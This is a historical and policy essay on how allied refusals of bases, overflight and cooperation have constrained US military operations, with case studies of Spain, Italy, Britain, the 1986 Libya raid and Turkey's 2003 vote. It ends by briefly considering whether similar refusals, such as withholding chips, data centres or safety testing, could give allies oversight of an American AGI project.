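# Allied refusal of bases, overflight and cooperation as leverage over the United States, and whether it could enforce oversight of AGI

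## What allies can refuse, and how consent works

American forces that operate abroad usually need permission from other governments to enter their territory, use bases there or fly through their airspace. Allies mostly grant it but occasionally refuse. A refusal might change what Washington does, or it might only make the operation longer and more expensive. Which of these happens also matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because allies could in principle refuse things that an American project to build it might need.

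### Access, basing and overflight

Military planners call these permissions access, basing and overflight, or ABO. Access lets forces enter a country, basing lets them operate from airfields and ports there, and overflight lets them cross its airspace. The country whose territory the forces use is the host state. A host state has leverage if it can change what the United States does by refusing permission or threatening to.

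The United States depends on its allies partly because of geography. Since the Second World War it has tried to meet threats far from its own shores, an approach that Brookings' *The end of the American way of war?* (2026) describes as resting on naval power and a network of allies that grant access, basing and overflight (ABO). In 1990 and 1991 this network let the United States assemble more than half a million troops around the Persian Gulf within a few months of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

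Overflight is governed by Article 3 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1948). The treaty's general rules apply only to civil aircraft. Article 3 classes military, customs and police aircraft as state aircraft, which may not cross or land in another country "without authorization by special agreement or otherwise, and in accordance with the terms thereof". The words "or otherwise" mean that a government can give permission by treaty or by something as simple as a stamped form. The closing words allow it to limit that permission to stated purposes, targets or procedures. The Convention defines territory as land and the territorial waters next to it, so an aircraft with enough fuel can fly around a country over the open sea without its permission.

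A country can let the United States base forces on its territory without letting them fight from there. Spain, for instance, has authorised the US Navy to base six AEGIS ships, which carry missile-defence radar, permanently at Rota on its southern coast, in an agreement the US government published on GovInfo. But the Spanish government in office when a war comes decides whether American forces may use Spanish territory for that war, and it can refuse while leaving the base open.

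### Spain's written agreement

Spain and the United States signed their present defence agreement in 1988 and amended it in 2002 and 2012. The Spanish defence ministry's *Convenio de cooperación para la defensa* (2014) contains the consolidated text and a commentary. Under Article 2, American forces may use facilities on Spanish bases, and Spanish waters and airspace, for objectives within the "bilateral or multilateral" scope of the agreement. Any use beyond those objectives needs the Spanish government's prior authorisation.

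Who decides, and how fast, depends on the flight:

| Type of American flight | Who approves it | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft stationed in Spain, using the agreed bases | Nobody separately; the crew files a flight plan | None |
| Logistics flights without dignitaries, dangerous goods or cargo that Spain might find controversial | The Permanent Committee, through a general permit each quarter | 24 hours, as a notification |
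| Other flights within the agreement's objectives | The Permanent Committee, case by case | 48 hours |
| Flights for objectives outside Article 2 | The Spanish government | No fixed period |

The Permanent Committee is a joint body with a Spanish and an American section. For a case-by-case flight, the American section submits a request stating the aircraft, the route and the purpose of the mission. The Spanish section normally consults the air force and the navy, then returns a copy stamped as authorised or denied. The Americans must normally give 48 hours' notice, but this does not set a deadline for Spain's reply. In an emergency they can ask at once, even orally, if they explain the urgency.

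The United States would still need consent if it were attacked. If either country is threatened or attacked while acting within the agreement's objectives, Article 12 calls for urgent consultations, and the two governments agree on when and how the United States may use the facilities. Each country keeps its right to immediate self-defence.

The United States breaches the agreement if it uses the bases for a purpose outside it without authorisation. It can be hard to decide which purposes fall outside the agreement, and to detect a breach. Spain barred the use of Rota and the air base at Morón for the war against Iran in March 2026. Ara's *What can the United States do at the Rota base?* (2026) reports that Spain's foreign minister argued that neither the agreement nor the UN Charter covered the offensive. Jordi Calvo, a researcher at the Centre Delàs, told the newspaper that the agreement's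 text supported this reading because it concerns defence cooperation with specific shared objectives. He also doubted that Spain could monitor every movement at the bases. Pol Molas, president of the Society for Military Studies, said that American crews could declare another destination and that Spanish military police would not intervene on the runway.

Spain has more formal powers over the bases than this suggests. A Spanish officer commands each base, can enter every American facility under agreed procedures for classified areas, and receives a yearly account of the weapons held there. He still can't learn from any of this where a tanker aircraft will go after take-off. Yet NPR reported in WYSU's *A rift between Spain and Trump widens over Spanish opposition* (2026) that the Americans moved more than a dozen refuelling aircraft out of Spain once they could not launch their missions from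 there. American forces therefore appear to have followed the rule, at least for the tankers, even though Spain could hardly check that they did. Calvo's explanation is that they had plenty of other bases.

### Italy's rule on combat missions

Italy allows American forces to use its bases only for "logistics and operations that do not involve bombing", Foreign Minister Antonio Tajani told the Senate, as quoted in Adnkronos' *Iran crisis* (2026). He based this on agreements of 1954, which Defence Minister Guido Crosetto listed for the lower house in April 2026, according to Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto stenografico dell'Assemblea* (2026). An air agreement of June 1954 limits what American aircraft may do in Italy. An infrastructure agreement of October 1954, updated in 1973, led to a memorandum in 1995 and then to technical arrangements for individual bases, including one in 2006 for Sigonella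 in Sicily.

Both 1954 texts are secret, and Italy cannot declassify them without American consent. Outsiders therefore know the rule only from ministers and officials, whose accounts differ slightly. AFP's *Italy denied use of base to some US aircraft headed to Mideast* (2026) reports that the agreements allow only logistical use, which is narrower than Tajani's version. The difference matters for surveillance drones, which are neither cargo planes nor bombers. Crosetto counted 1,293 drone flights at Sigonella in 2022 and 338 in 2025, and he treated them as routine under the treaties.

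Flights covered by the agreements need no new political decision. A combat mission needs the government's authorisation, and according to AFP the government must first get parliament's approval. It is unclear how binding that second requirement is. In L'Unione Sarda's *Italy denies Sigonella to US bombers*, Crosetto said that "it was decided to always involve Parliament", which sounds like a political commitment rather than a treaty term. Emanuele Loperfido, a deputy from the governing party, also told the chamber that an earlier government had let aircraft bomb Yugoslavia from the base at Aviano and had informed parliament only afterwards. He was criticising the opposition, but if his account is right, a future government in a hurry has a precedent for skipping the vote.

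The need to consult parliament also limits how quickly a government can consent. In March 2026 the United States asked to land aircraft at Sigonella when they were already in the air on a combat mission, and a defence ministry source told AFP that Italy refused because there was no time to consult parliament. A slow procedure therefore blocks urgent requests, even those parliament might have approved given more time.

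A breach in Italy would be a combat mission flown without that authorisation. The defence staff who handle requests day to day are supposed to catch such cases, and according to a statement in Il Sole 24 Ore, they have refused requests that went beyond the treaties. The treaties are secret, so the public cannot check this claim against them.

### Britain's joint decision

American bombers came to eastern England during the Berlin crisis of 1948, officially on temporary duty, and American forces have been in the country ever since. Clement Attlee's government wanted a say in their use and reached an understanding with Washington in October 1951. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan later told the House of Commons that it "depended upon no formal document" (Hansard, 1957). Attlee's successor, Winston Churchill, and President Harry Truman then put the understanding into a joint statement on 9 January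 1952 (Truman Library, 1952). Under it, any emergency use of the bases would be "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments, based on the circumstances at the time.

The formula omits almost all the details a lawyer would want. It names the two governments as the deciders and gives parliament no part. It doesn't define "emergency", set a notice period or provide a procedure for handling disagreement, though in 1958 officials from both countries worked out how their governments would reach a decision to retaliate against a Soviet attack.

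Members of Parliament tried several times to get ministers to say more. In December 1951 Sydney Silverman asked whether the American atomic forces would have to leave if the United States entered a war that Britain did not want to join. Churchill replied by reciting the formula (Hansard 1951). George Brown later asked which part of it governed the decision to put American bombers on fifteen-minute alert, and was told that it covered the use of the bases, not the readiness of the forces there (Hansard 1957). Macmillan went slightly further, confirming that joint decision was not limited to nuclear weapons (Hansard 1960).

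So the United States would be in breach if it used the bases in an emergency without British agreement, provided both sides accepted that there was an emergency. Anthony Eden, Churchill's foreign secretary, understood the formula as a general commitment to "prior agreement", according to an American record at the National Security Archive. On that reading, Britain has a veto. But the wording could also mean that the Americans need only consult London before acting, and the statement has no rule for which government would prevail. The vagueness helps a British prime minister, who can attach conditions to a particular request without reopening a treaty.

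In all these countries, whether American forces need fresh approval for a flight depends largely on how officials classify it. If the standing permission covers the flight, they can go ahead unless the host intervenes. If it doesn't, they must wait for the host's approval, and silence has the same effect as a refusal (in Britain, only if Eden was right). Both governments therefore have reason to dispute the classification. Spain, for example, treated refueling bombers as part of the war, though it could be called logistics because the tanker itself drops no bombs.

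### Flights, bases and deliveries

Permissions also differ in how long they give the host leverage. An overflight permit covers a single flight, so the host has no leverage over that flight once the aircraft has left its airspace. But the United States has to ask again for each new flight, which gives the host many chances to refuse during a long campaign, compared with one for a single raid.

A base needs the host's continuous permission. The host can narrow its consent, attach new conditions or withdraw it, and the more the United States has built there, the more it would lose if consent ended. But closing a base is slow. The Spanish agreement provides for written notice of termination, followed by consultations while American forces withdraw. That gives Washington time to prepare a substitute, meaning another base, route or partner that can do the same job. Whether the threat gives the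 host any leverage may depend on the substitution time, which is how long the United States needs to bring the substitute into use.

An ally cannot take back fuel it has pumped into an American tanker, ammunition it has delivered, or intelligence that someone in Washington has already read. Its leverage is that it can refuse the next delivery, or withhold spare parts and repairs if the goods need them.

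One refuelling mission can involve every kind of permission. The tanker is at Morón because Spain still allows American forces there. It takes off for a particular war only if Spain agrees to that use. If it took on Spanish fuel the day before, Spain can no longer control how that fuel is used.

The same differences apply to AI. AGI means artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Oversight means that outsiders can inspect an AI project and set and enforce limits on it. Allies that wanted oversight of an American AGI project might refuse to supply chips or chipmaking equipment, host data centres, share intelligence, or help test models for safety. Chips are deliveries, so a supplier would have to refuse before they shipped. A data centre, which uses large numbers of specialised chips to train and run AI models, is closer to a base, since it needs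 land, electricity and the host's legal permission for as long as it operates. An ally cannot take back intelligence it has already shared. Safety testing can be a one-off favour or a standing arrangement, and an ally that tests each new model can refuse each time.

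## France and Spain refuse overflight for the 1986 raid on Libya

European allies had already refused the United States on a large scale in October 1973, when it was flying arms to Israel after Egypt and Syria attacked. Most European governments would not let the transport planes land or cross their airspace. Portugal let them refuel at Lajes, its base in the Azores, and that was enough to keep the airlift going because the planes could fly from there through the Strait of Gibraltar and along the Mediterranean to Israel.

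In 1986 the United States wanted to send bombers, and it again needed a way around the countries that refused.

### The request

On 5 April 1986 a bomb at La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers, killed three people and injured more than 200. American intelligence had intercepted messages that tied the attack to Libya, then ruled by Muammar Gaddafi. In *Cold War*, an extract from his memoirs, Secretary of State George Shultz recalls that officials at a White House meeting on 7 April decided to ask Britain for a base for F-111 bombers and France for permission to fly them south across its territory. President Ronald Reagan authorised the strike two days later. Margaret Thatcher agreed to the use of British bases, with conditions.

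In *Libya*, a letter that reached Paris on 12 April, Reagan pressed President François Mitterrand of France for an immediate decision and warned against "luke-warm support or no support at all from our closest allies". According to the diary of Jacques Attali, Mitterrand's adviser, Mitterrand did not answer until he had met Reagan's envoy, Vernon Walters, on 14 April. *Time* reported that France had refused before that meeting. Perhaps French officials first refused informally and Mitterrand then confirmed it, but either way the refusal came very late.

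By the time Mitterrand met Walters, the United States had a substitute route and nearly had the fuel to fly it. James Jimenez, an F-111 pilot, recalls in Smithsonian magazine's *Above & Beyond* that when crews assembled on 13 April, France and Spain already seemed unlikely to agree, and the planned route went around Spain. Extra tankers were arriving at English bases that weekend.

Spain's refusal is harder to date because the two sides disagreed about whether Walters had made a proper request. Walters implied that Spain had said no before he reached Madrid on 12 April, and remarked that it is sometimes better not to ask. Prime Minister Felipe González said that Walters did ask, though only hypothetically. Time reported that Walters asked whether Spain would permit overflight or, failing that, let tankers from Spanish bases refuel the bombers over the Atlantic. González said no to both. Other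 European leaders complained that Walters had spoken only of what might happen, and that they had not known an attack was days or hours away.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *El Dorado Canyon* (1999) and American Air Museum's *Operation El Dorado Canyon* also list Italy and West Germany among the allies that would not cooperate in a strike. The Air Force's own history is more precise. In *Raid on Libya*, Endicott writes that Walters pressed all five governments for tougher sanctions but discussed support for a raid only with Britain, France and Spain. Shultz also remembers a plan to consult Italy, not to ask it for passage. Italy and West Germany may well have opposed the raid, but there is no good evidence that either refused an overflight request, and the route across France did not depend on them.

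### The length of the detour

The bombers flew south past Portugal, turned east through the Strait of Gibraltar and crossed the Mediterranean to Libya. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the round trip at 6,400 miles and 13 hours, compared with about two hours for a standard F-111 sortie in NATO.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the refusals, because Libya is a long way from England by any route. Mulligan estimates in *Mobility Operations* that the detour added roughly 2,600 miles to the round trip, so a round trip across France would have been about 3,800 miles. At the actual mission's average speed of just over 490 miles an hour, that would have taken nearly eight hours, almost four times as long as a normal sortie. The refusals added the other five hours or so.

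Other sources give different distances:

| Measure | Figures | How they fit together |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | "Almost 6,000" miles (Endicott); 6,400 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, Mulligan); 7,000, from 3,500 each way (U.S. Air Force) | Endicott may be counting nautical miles, which would make his figure almost 6,900 ordinary miles |
| Added by the detour | 2,600 miles (Mulligan); 2,800 km, or about 1,740 miles, for France alone (*The United States bombing of Lybia*) | The lower figure may leave out Spain's share |
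| Refuellings per bomber | 8 (U.S. Air Force, American Air Museum); 8 to 12 (Air & Space Forces Magazine); at least 11 (Jimenez) | Eight may have been the plan, with extra top-ups in flight |

The 7,000-mile total comes from the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *1986*, which also gives four refuellings each way. But Jimenez refuelled ten times before he attacked and needed a tanker again afterwards. The 2,800 km figure is the weakest in the table because its source, the web history *The United States bombing of Lybia*, doesn't show the calculation. Mulligan's estimate is better, though it is also a round number.

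The extra distance also required more tankers, and Jimenez remembers that the planners struggled to collect enough. Some came from Louisiana, California and North Carolina. Off the Iberian coast he watched six large KC-10 tankers refuel from six others, which had just refuelled from six smaller KC-135s, while the bombers waited. Few of the bomber crews had refuelled from a KC-10 before, and they had to do it at night in radio silence.

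### The attack

Twenty-four F-111F bombers began taking off from Lakenheath in eastern England at 17:36 GMT on 14 April, and five EF-111 jamming aircraft took off from another base. Six of the bombers were spares and turned back after the first refuelling. The other eighteen reached the Tripoli area around midnight GMT (2 a.m. in Libya), nearly six and a half hours after the first take-off. At the same time, Navy aircraft from the carriers *America* and *Coral Sea* attacked two targets at Benghazi.

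Endicott's account makes it possible to follow all eighteen bombers:

| Target | Bombers sent | Dropped bombs | Aborted or went astray | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bab al-Aziziyah barracks, Tripoli | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Tripoli airport, military side | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Sidi Bilal training camp | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 11 | 6 | 1 |

Air & Space Forces Magazine says only four aircraft dropped successfully, while seven missed, six aborted and one was lost. The two accounts agree if Endicott's eleven are the four that succeeded plus the seven that missed. Some of the "misses" still did damage, since Endicott reports that reconnaissance found severe damage at every target. One crew attacking the barracks misread its radar and bombed near the French embassy. The U.S. Air Force puts the toll on the ground at 37 killed and 93 injured.

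The lost aircraft, call sign Karma 52, crashed into the sea before reaching its target, killing Captain Fernando Ribas-Dominicci and Captain Paul Lorence. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a surface-to-air missile almost certainly hit it, because others saw it on fire in the air. If so, the detour was not the immediate cause of the loss, though it may have given the Libyans more warning. An official in Malta alerted them at least half an hour before the attack, but aircraft flying over France would also have had to cross the Mediterranean.

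The long flight explains some of the failures. The rules of engagement required a crew to abort if any navigation or weapon-guidance system was not fully working, and the F-111's electronics were fragile. Endicott blames the high abort rate on the combination of these two factors and the extreme length of the mission. He reports that the targeting, weapons and terrain-following systems on all eighteen bombers were working after the first refuelling, but at least four bombers then aborted because of equipment faults. On the figures above, the detour added about two and a half hours to the outward flight, which gave the equipment more time to fail.

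But the direct route would still have left several hours for faults to develop, and other problems had little to do with distance. Jimenez says planners gave every crew the wrong coordinates for a tower on the Italian island of Lampedusa, their last navigation check before Libya. His weapons officer noticed the error, but crews that corrected their systems to match the bad coordinates missed. The barracks showed up poorly on radar, and the wing's commander had thought from the start that nine aircraft were too many to send there, because the Libyan gunners would be ready for the later ones. One crew flew the wrong way after its final refuelling, possibly because of fatigue, though nobody seems to have established that.

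### Why France and Spain refused

Spain had good reason to fear reprisals. *Diario de acontecimientos referentes a España* (Serrano Padilla, 1986), a chronology of Spanish foreign affairs, records that Madrid recalled its ambassador from Tripoli on 10 April after Gaddafi repeatedly threatened Spain and Italy. The next day González twice telephoned his Italian counterpart about an urgent European meeting. He later criticised the American raid and called Gaddafi's threats unacceptable. Gaddafi then offered to leave southern Europe alone if Spain and Italy barred the American fleet from their waters and forbade the use of their bases against Libya.

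González also had to consider voters, and he called an election on 23 April, nine days after the bombers took off. His government was already preparing talks on cutting the American military presence, and the Los Angeles Times' *F-16s Must Go, U.S. Reportedly Told by Spain* traces the later removal of an American fighter wing to a pledge he made to the electorate in 1986. It would have been awkward to promise fewer American forces while helping them bomb Libya. Yet Spain had kept Rota open to American forces, and an F-111 with an overheating engine landed there on the way home.

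Ambassador Emmanuel de Margerie explained the French refusal in the Los Angeles Times' *French Position on U.S. Bombing Raid on Libya*. He wrote that force risked a spiral of violence, and that Paris had offered immediate consultations on how to deal with terrorism and its sponsors. Washington replied that there was no time. Time magazine adds that Prime Minister Jacques Chirac's new government was trying to free eight French hostages in Lebanon. Foreign Minister Jean-Bernard Raimond listed hostage-taking and the safety of French residents among the dangers in the Mediterranean when he addressed parliament on 16 April, but he did not mention the overflight request, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1986).

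American critics suspected that trade was the real motive, and Air & Space Forces Magazine still cites fear of lost business. De Margerie replied that France had bought no Libyan oil in January or March, had cut its trade with Libya to a quarter of its level three years earlier, and had fewer than 800 citizens there. He was defending his government, so his word alone isn't proof. But his critics could have checked these figures, which suggest that trade was a minor consideration at most.

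*The United States bombing of Lybia* states as fact that Mitterrand refused because he wanted a much bigger operation that would remove Gaddafi. The claim isn't absurd, since French aircraft had bombed a Libyan airfield in northern Chad weeks earlier. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's archive entry *Libya* also lists a conversation between Mitterrand and Walters, apparently from February 1986, about "possible cooperation over Libya".

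The evidence against the claim that Mitterrand was impatient for a larger war is stronger. France's official reply asked for consultations and warned against escalation. In September 1986, Mitterrand turned down the Reagan administration's offer of logistical support for a French attack on Libyan troops in Chad, the Los Angeles Times reported in *French Reject U.S. Aid Against Libya*. Driving an army out of Chad is a smaller aim than overthrowing Gaddafi, so his refusal does not disprove the claim, but it is hard to reconcile with it.

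Even without that claim, the refusal does not look like a serious attempt to restrain the United States. De Margerie wrote that France "neither approved nor disapproved" the raid, and France joined Britain and the United States in vetoing a Security Council resolution condemning it, which a government determined to stop the bombing is unlikely to have done. The simplest reading is that Mitterrand wanted to keep France out of an operation it had not planned and could not control. González objected more openly, but he too seems mainly to have wanted to keep his country out of it.

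### What the refusals changed

The refusals made the raid longer, harder and riskier, but it went ahead on the chosen night. They may not have made it smaller. A pilot told Defense Media Network that the original plan was to send eighteen F-111s if France agreed and only six if they had to fly the long way round. The White House sent eighteen by the longer route.

The decision also hurt French tourism. The Los Angeles Times article *On Libya, the French May Indeed Be Misunderstood* reported that Americans had withdrawn more than 5,000 Air France reservations, and that some authorities estimated spring tourism from across the Atlantic had fallen by 30 to 50 per cent. Fear of terrorism and a weak dollar explain part of this. The quarrel between the governments was short, and Reagan and Mitterrand made a show of reconciliation in Tokyo in May, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Reagan,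 Mitterrand Agree to Fresh Start*.

If anything, the raid put more pressure on the allies than their refusals put on the United States. Shultz believed that it alarmed European governments into acting against Libya, and they soon forced sharp cuts in the staff of Libyan missions. Refusing overflight did not keep Spain out of the dispute for long. On 25 April it announced that it was expelling eleven Libyans under a European Community decision, and five days later Libya ordered out more than seventy Spanish workers.

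A British refusal would have mattered more, because the F-111s flew from bases in Britain. The United States might still have attacked with carrier aircraft alone. John Lehman, a former Navy secretary, later argued that the two carriers could have carried out the whole raid. Air Force officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that hitting all five targets would have taken at least one more carrier. Reagan had ordered a third, the *Enterprise*, to the Mediterranean. It was nuclear-powered and needed Egypt's permission to use the Suez Canal, but Egypt said there was not enough time to change its policy on such ships.

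## Turkey refuses passage to American troops in 2003

In 2003 the United States wanted to drive an armoured division through Turkey into northern Iraq. A Turkish refusal would be harder to get around than the refusals of 1986, when American aircraft could fly around the countries that denied them passage. The only other countries with roads into northern Iraq were Syria and Iran, and neither would help.

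### The plan for a northern front

American planners wanted to invade Iraq from two directions. The main force would attack from Kuwait in the south, while the 4th Infantry Division, based in Texas, would cross from Turkey to open a northern front and divide the Iraqi army.

Washington first asked to send more than 80,000 troops, according to the Congressional Research Service's May 2003 report *Iraq*. Turkey offered to take 15,000, which the Pentagon considered too few. The proposal that eventually went to the Turkish parliament was for 62,000 troops, 255 warplanes and 65 helicopters, for six months. Turkey had never hosted American forces on this scale. It had 25,000 American troops at the height of the Cold War, and in the Gulf War of 1991 the United States used Turkish airspace and air bases but didn't ask to bring in an army.

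The United States sent much of the equipment before it had permission to move troops through Turkey. On 6 February parliament let about 3,500 American personnel into the country for three months to improve bases and ports. Under that agreement the Americans unloaded vehicles and moved some of them close to the Iraqi border. About 36 ships carrying the division's equipment waited off the coast. Its soldiers were still in Texas in mid-March, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Turkey ponders 11th-hour approval of US troop presence*.

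### The bargaining

Turkey was recovering from its worst recession in more than fifty years, and its government expected a war next door to make things worse. Turks put their losses from the 1991 war and the closed Iraqi border at $30 billion to $100 billion, and felt that nobody had compensated them. *An Accident on the Road to U.S.-Turkish Cooperation in Iraq* (Cagaptay, 2003) gives estimates of $8 billion to $50 billion for the cost of a new war. Turkish negotiators reportedly asked for $32 billion to $92 billion.

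Reports of the American offer also vary widely, mostly because they mix grants with loans. The Congressional Research Service separates them:

| Part of the offer | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Military aid | $2 billion | Grant |
| Economic aid | $4 billion | Grant, which Turkey could use to back guaranteed loans |
| Guaranteed loans | Up to $24 billion | Private loans at lower interest, which Turkey would repay |
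| Bridge loan | $8.5 billion | Immediate loan from the US Treasury, which Turkey would repay out of the $24 billion |

Secretary of State Colin Powell confirmed that the whole offer would have cost the US Treasury $6 billion. If Turkey had used all $4 billion of economic aid to back loans, it would have received $2 billion in grants and $24 billion in loans, a total of $26 billion. The broadcaster RFE/RL (2003) reported "up to $30 billion", which seems to count the economic aid twice by adding the $24 billion in loans to the full $6 billion. DW's *Turkish Leadership Weighs Second Vote on U.S. Troops* puts the offer at $15 billion in loans and grants, probably the $6 billion plus the bridge loan.

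The two governments also had to agree about the Kurds. Since 1991 Iraqi Kurds had run much of northern Iraq under the protection of American and British aircraft based at Incirlik in southern Turkey. Turkish leaders feared that war in Iraq would turn this region into an independent state and encourage separatists at home, where fighting with Kurdish guerrillas had killed 30,000 people between 1984 and 1999. They wanted a written American assurance that Iraq would remain one country. American officials told them that Washington opposed Kurdish control of Mosul and Kirkuk, the main cities of the oil-producing north. Turkey's defence minister said that Turkish officers would be present when the Americans gave weapons to Kurdish fighters and when they later collected the weapons.

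Turkey also wanted to send its own troops into Iraq behind the Americans. Under the reported terms, they would have occupied a strip about 20 kilometres deep for 18 months without fighting Saddam Hussein's forces. The Congressional Research Service says this could have brought the number of Turkish troops there to 40,000. Morton Abramowitz, a former American ambassador to Turkey, gave a figure of 10,000 to 15,000 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ*. Neither figure is firm, because the negotiators never completed the agreement.

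Ankara described the strip as a way to stop refugees at the border. Iraqi Kurds suspected that Turkey wanted to control them, and the size of the force gave them some reason for suspicion. Massoud Barzani, who led one of the two main Kurdish parties, rejected any Turkish intervention. His party sent militia to the border, and some of its officials predicted fighting. American concessions to Turkey alarmed the Kurds, whose help the Americans also wanted.

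The talks were still going on when parliament voted. According to the parliament's official minutes, TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2003), the opposition deputy Önder Sav quoted the foreign minister in the public part of the debate as admitting that he had hoped to finish the talks by then.

### The vote of 1 March

Under Article 92 of the Turkish constitution, parliament must approve both the presence of foreign troops in Turkey and the dispatch of Turkish troops abroad. The government put both requests into one motion. Sav complained that he had expected two separate motions. He also pointed out that the version read to the chamber allowed foreign aircraft to cross Turkish airspace, while the text ministers had signed did not mention this. The speaker, Bülent Arınç, replied that he had been told it was a clerical error and that he had demanded a stamped copy of the correct text.

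Parliament then went into closed session for about four hours. Deputies coming out told reporters that the motion had passed. Arınç reopened the public session at 19:37, announced that it had not, and closed the sitting a minute later. The minutes give this count:

| | Deputies |
|---|---|
| In favour | 264 |
| Against | 250 |
| Abstained | 19 |
| Total taking part | 533 |
| Majority needed | 267 |

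The government needed 267 votes, a majority of the 533 participants, and fell three short. DW's *Turkish Parliament Refuses to Allow U.S. Troops In* (2003) gives 251 votes against, but that would make 534 participants, one more than the official total.

More deputies voted for the motion than against it, but it failed because 19 abstained. Without the abstainers, it would have passed with 51.4 per cent of the remaining 514 votes.

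### Why the motion failed

The governing Justice and Development Party (AKP) had won 363 of the 550 seats four months earlier. At that day's attendance, it could have lost 96 of its own deputies and still won without votes from other parties. Its leaders expected 30 to 40 to object, according to Cagaptay.

Cagaptay and the Congressional Research Service both say that 99 AKP deputies voted against. This is hard to reconcile with the count. If all 264 votes in favour came from the AKP, 99 votes against would account for the rest of the party, leaving nobody to abstain or stay away. The figure may be the AKP's 363 seats minus the 264 votes in favour, which would include abstainers and absentees. But the rebellion was still large. Deputies outside the AKP held only 187 seats, so at least 63 of the 250 votes against must have come from the party.

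The party had two leaders, and neither campaigned hard for the motion. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan ran the party but could not yet sit in parliament because of an earlier political ban. Abdullah Gül was prime minister in his place and had accepted the American request very reluctantly. They gave their deputies a free vote, while the opposition voted as a bloc. The cabinet had unanimously sent the motion to parliament, but three ministers then voted against it. Arınç, who opposed the war, encouraged the rebels.

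The rebels had different reasons. Some religious deputies saw the invasion as an American war on Muslims, and nationalists suspected the United States of wanting to occupy Turkey. Kurdish members of the party worried about what the Turkish army would do to Kurds in Iraq.

Most voters agreed with the rebels. In a November 2002 survey by the Pew Research Center, Turks opposed letting American forces use Turkish bases against Iraq by 83 per cent to 13. Turkey's ambassador in Washington put opposition to the war at 95 per cent by the time of the vote, and about 50,000 people demonstrated near parliament that day. The waiting ships probably added to the opposition, because Turkish newspapers treated them as proof that Washington was taking Turkey's consent for granted.

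AKP leaders hoped that the army would give them political cover by publicly supporting the motion at a meeting of the National Security Council on 28 February, but the commanders declined. They may have wanted the AKP, which they distrusted, to take the blame alone, or they may have assumed that a party with two-thirds of the seats could pass the motion without their help. A few days after the vote, the chief of staff, General Hilmi Özkök, said that the army had agreed with the motion all along. Some deputies then offered to change their votes.

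President Ahmet Necdet Sezer, a former chief judge of the constitutional court, gave doubtful deputies a legal reason to refuse. Article 92 refers to cases deemed legitimate under international law, and Sezer argued that this required a new UN Security Council resolution authorising force. In the debate, Kemal Anadol of the opposition added that earlier Turkish deployments, including those to Somalia and Afghanistan, had rested on Security Council decisions. The Cyprus operation, he said, had rested on treaties that made Turkey a guarantor of the island. Burhan Kuzu, a constitutional lawyer in the AKP, answered that the phrase might apply only to declarations of war. His colleague Salih Kapusuz argued that parliament was the source of legitimacy, and asked whether Turks would also accept the Security Council resolution that denied recognition to Northern Cyprus.

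The margin was only three votes, so any of these could have changed the result. The army's silence is perhaps the most likely to have done so, since some deputies quickly changed their minds once Özkök spoke.

### What the refusal changed

President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney urged the Turkish leaders to try again. The leaders decided not to, and Washington withdrew its offer of aid and asked only for the use of Turkish airspace.

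Parliament approved American use of Turkish airspace on 20 March by 332 votes to 202, with one abstention. The Congressional Research Service dates the vote to 19 March, but VOA's *Turkish Parliament Authorizes Use of Airspace by US in Iraq War* (2003), published on the day of the vote, confirms 20 March. American aircraft could use eleven air corridors for six months, but they could not attack from Turkish bases or refuel there. Fox News reported that this ruled out using the roughly 50 American warplanes already at Incirlik.

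Even then the government kept its airspace closed for another day. It wanted to know the number of flights and their loads, and it wanted the United States to accept Turkish troops in northern Iraq. Washington refused, and on 21 March Turkey opened the corridors without conditions. It was the last NATO member to open its airspace. France and Germany, which strongly opposed the war, had already let American aircraft through.

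The ships carrying the 4th Infantry Division's equipment sailed for Kuwait, and the war began without the division. The northern front became a much lighter operation. Paratroopers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade flew over Turkey, dropped into northern Iraq and worked alongside Kurdish fighters. American armour did not reach Kirkuk until 13 April, three days after Kurdish militia had entered the city.

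With no heavy American force in the north, Saddam Hussein was also able to move infantry and Republican Guard units south to defend Baghdad. This could have cost more American lives, though the worst fears did not come true. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told a House committee on 27 March that the war would be closer to ending if the United States had an armoured force in the north.

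Turkey lost most of what it had negotiated. Washington had planned for Turkish troops to follow the Americans into Iraq, but now told Turkey to keep them out, and Turkey sent in no large new force. The Kurds took a leading role in the north, as Ankara had feared. When Kurdish forces entered Kirkuk, Powell promised to send American troops and invited Turkey to send a few military observers.

The Istanbul stock market fell by more than 12 per cent on the first trading day after the vote. Interest rates on government debt rose above 70 per cent, and came down only after Bush asked Congress on 24 March for $1 billion in aid to Turkey. Turkey could take the money as a grant or use it to secure up to $8.5 billion in loans. Officials said the aid did not depend on how much Turkey cooperated. But when Congress approved the aid in April, Congress barred payment if Turkey sent troops into northern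 Iraq on its own, unless the secretary of state granted an exception. On paper, refusing the troops reduced the grants available to Turkey from $6 billion to $1 billion.

Relations recovered enough that from April Turkey let trucks take food, fuel, water and medicine to American units in northern Iraq. Gül estimated that American purchases would exceed $1 billion.

### The argument over the missing northern front

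In 2005 an interviewer asked Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld what the greatest mistake of the war had been, and he named the failure to get the 4th Infantry Division through Turkey. He argued that with the division in the north, American forces would have captured or killed many more members of the old regime, and "the insurgency would have been at a lesser intensity than it is today", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Chief Reflects on Invasion Regrets*. According to CBS News' *Rumsfeld Rues Turkish Obstruction*, he also reasoned that because the Americans came from the south, much of Saddam's military and intelligence services had scattered into the northern cities by the time Baghdad fell.

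This argument has some merit, because a division coming down from Turkey would have been near the places where these men went to hide. But many of them had escaped from areas that American troops did reach, so more troops in the north would not necessarily have stopped them. Rumsfeld also had an obvious interest in blaming Ankara instead of the Pentagon.

Bernard Trainor, a retired Marine general, gave a different explanation, unrelated to the army's route, in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that Rumsfeld and his advisers had rejected advice about administering postwar Iraq because they had no interest in nation building. He also said they had relied on poor intelligence suggesting that Iraqis, especially Shiites in the south and Kurds in the north, would welcome the invasion.

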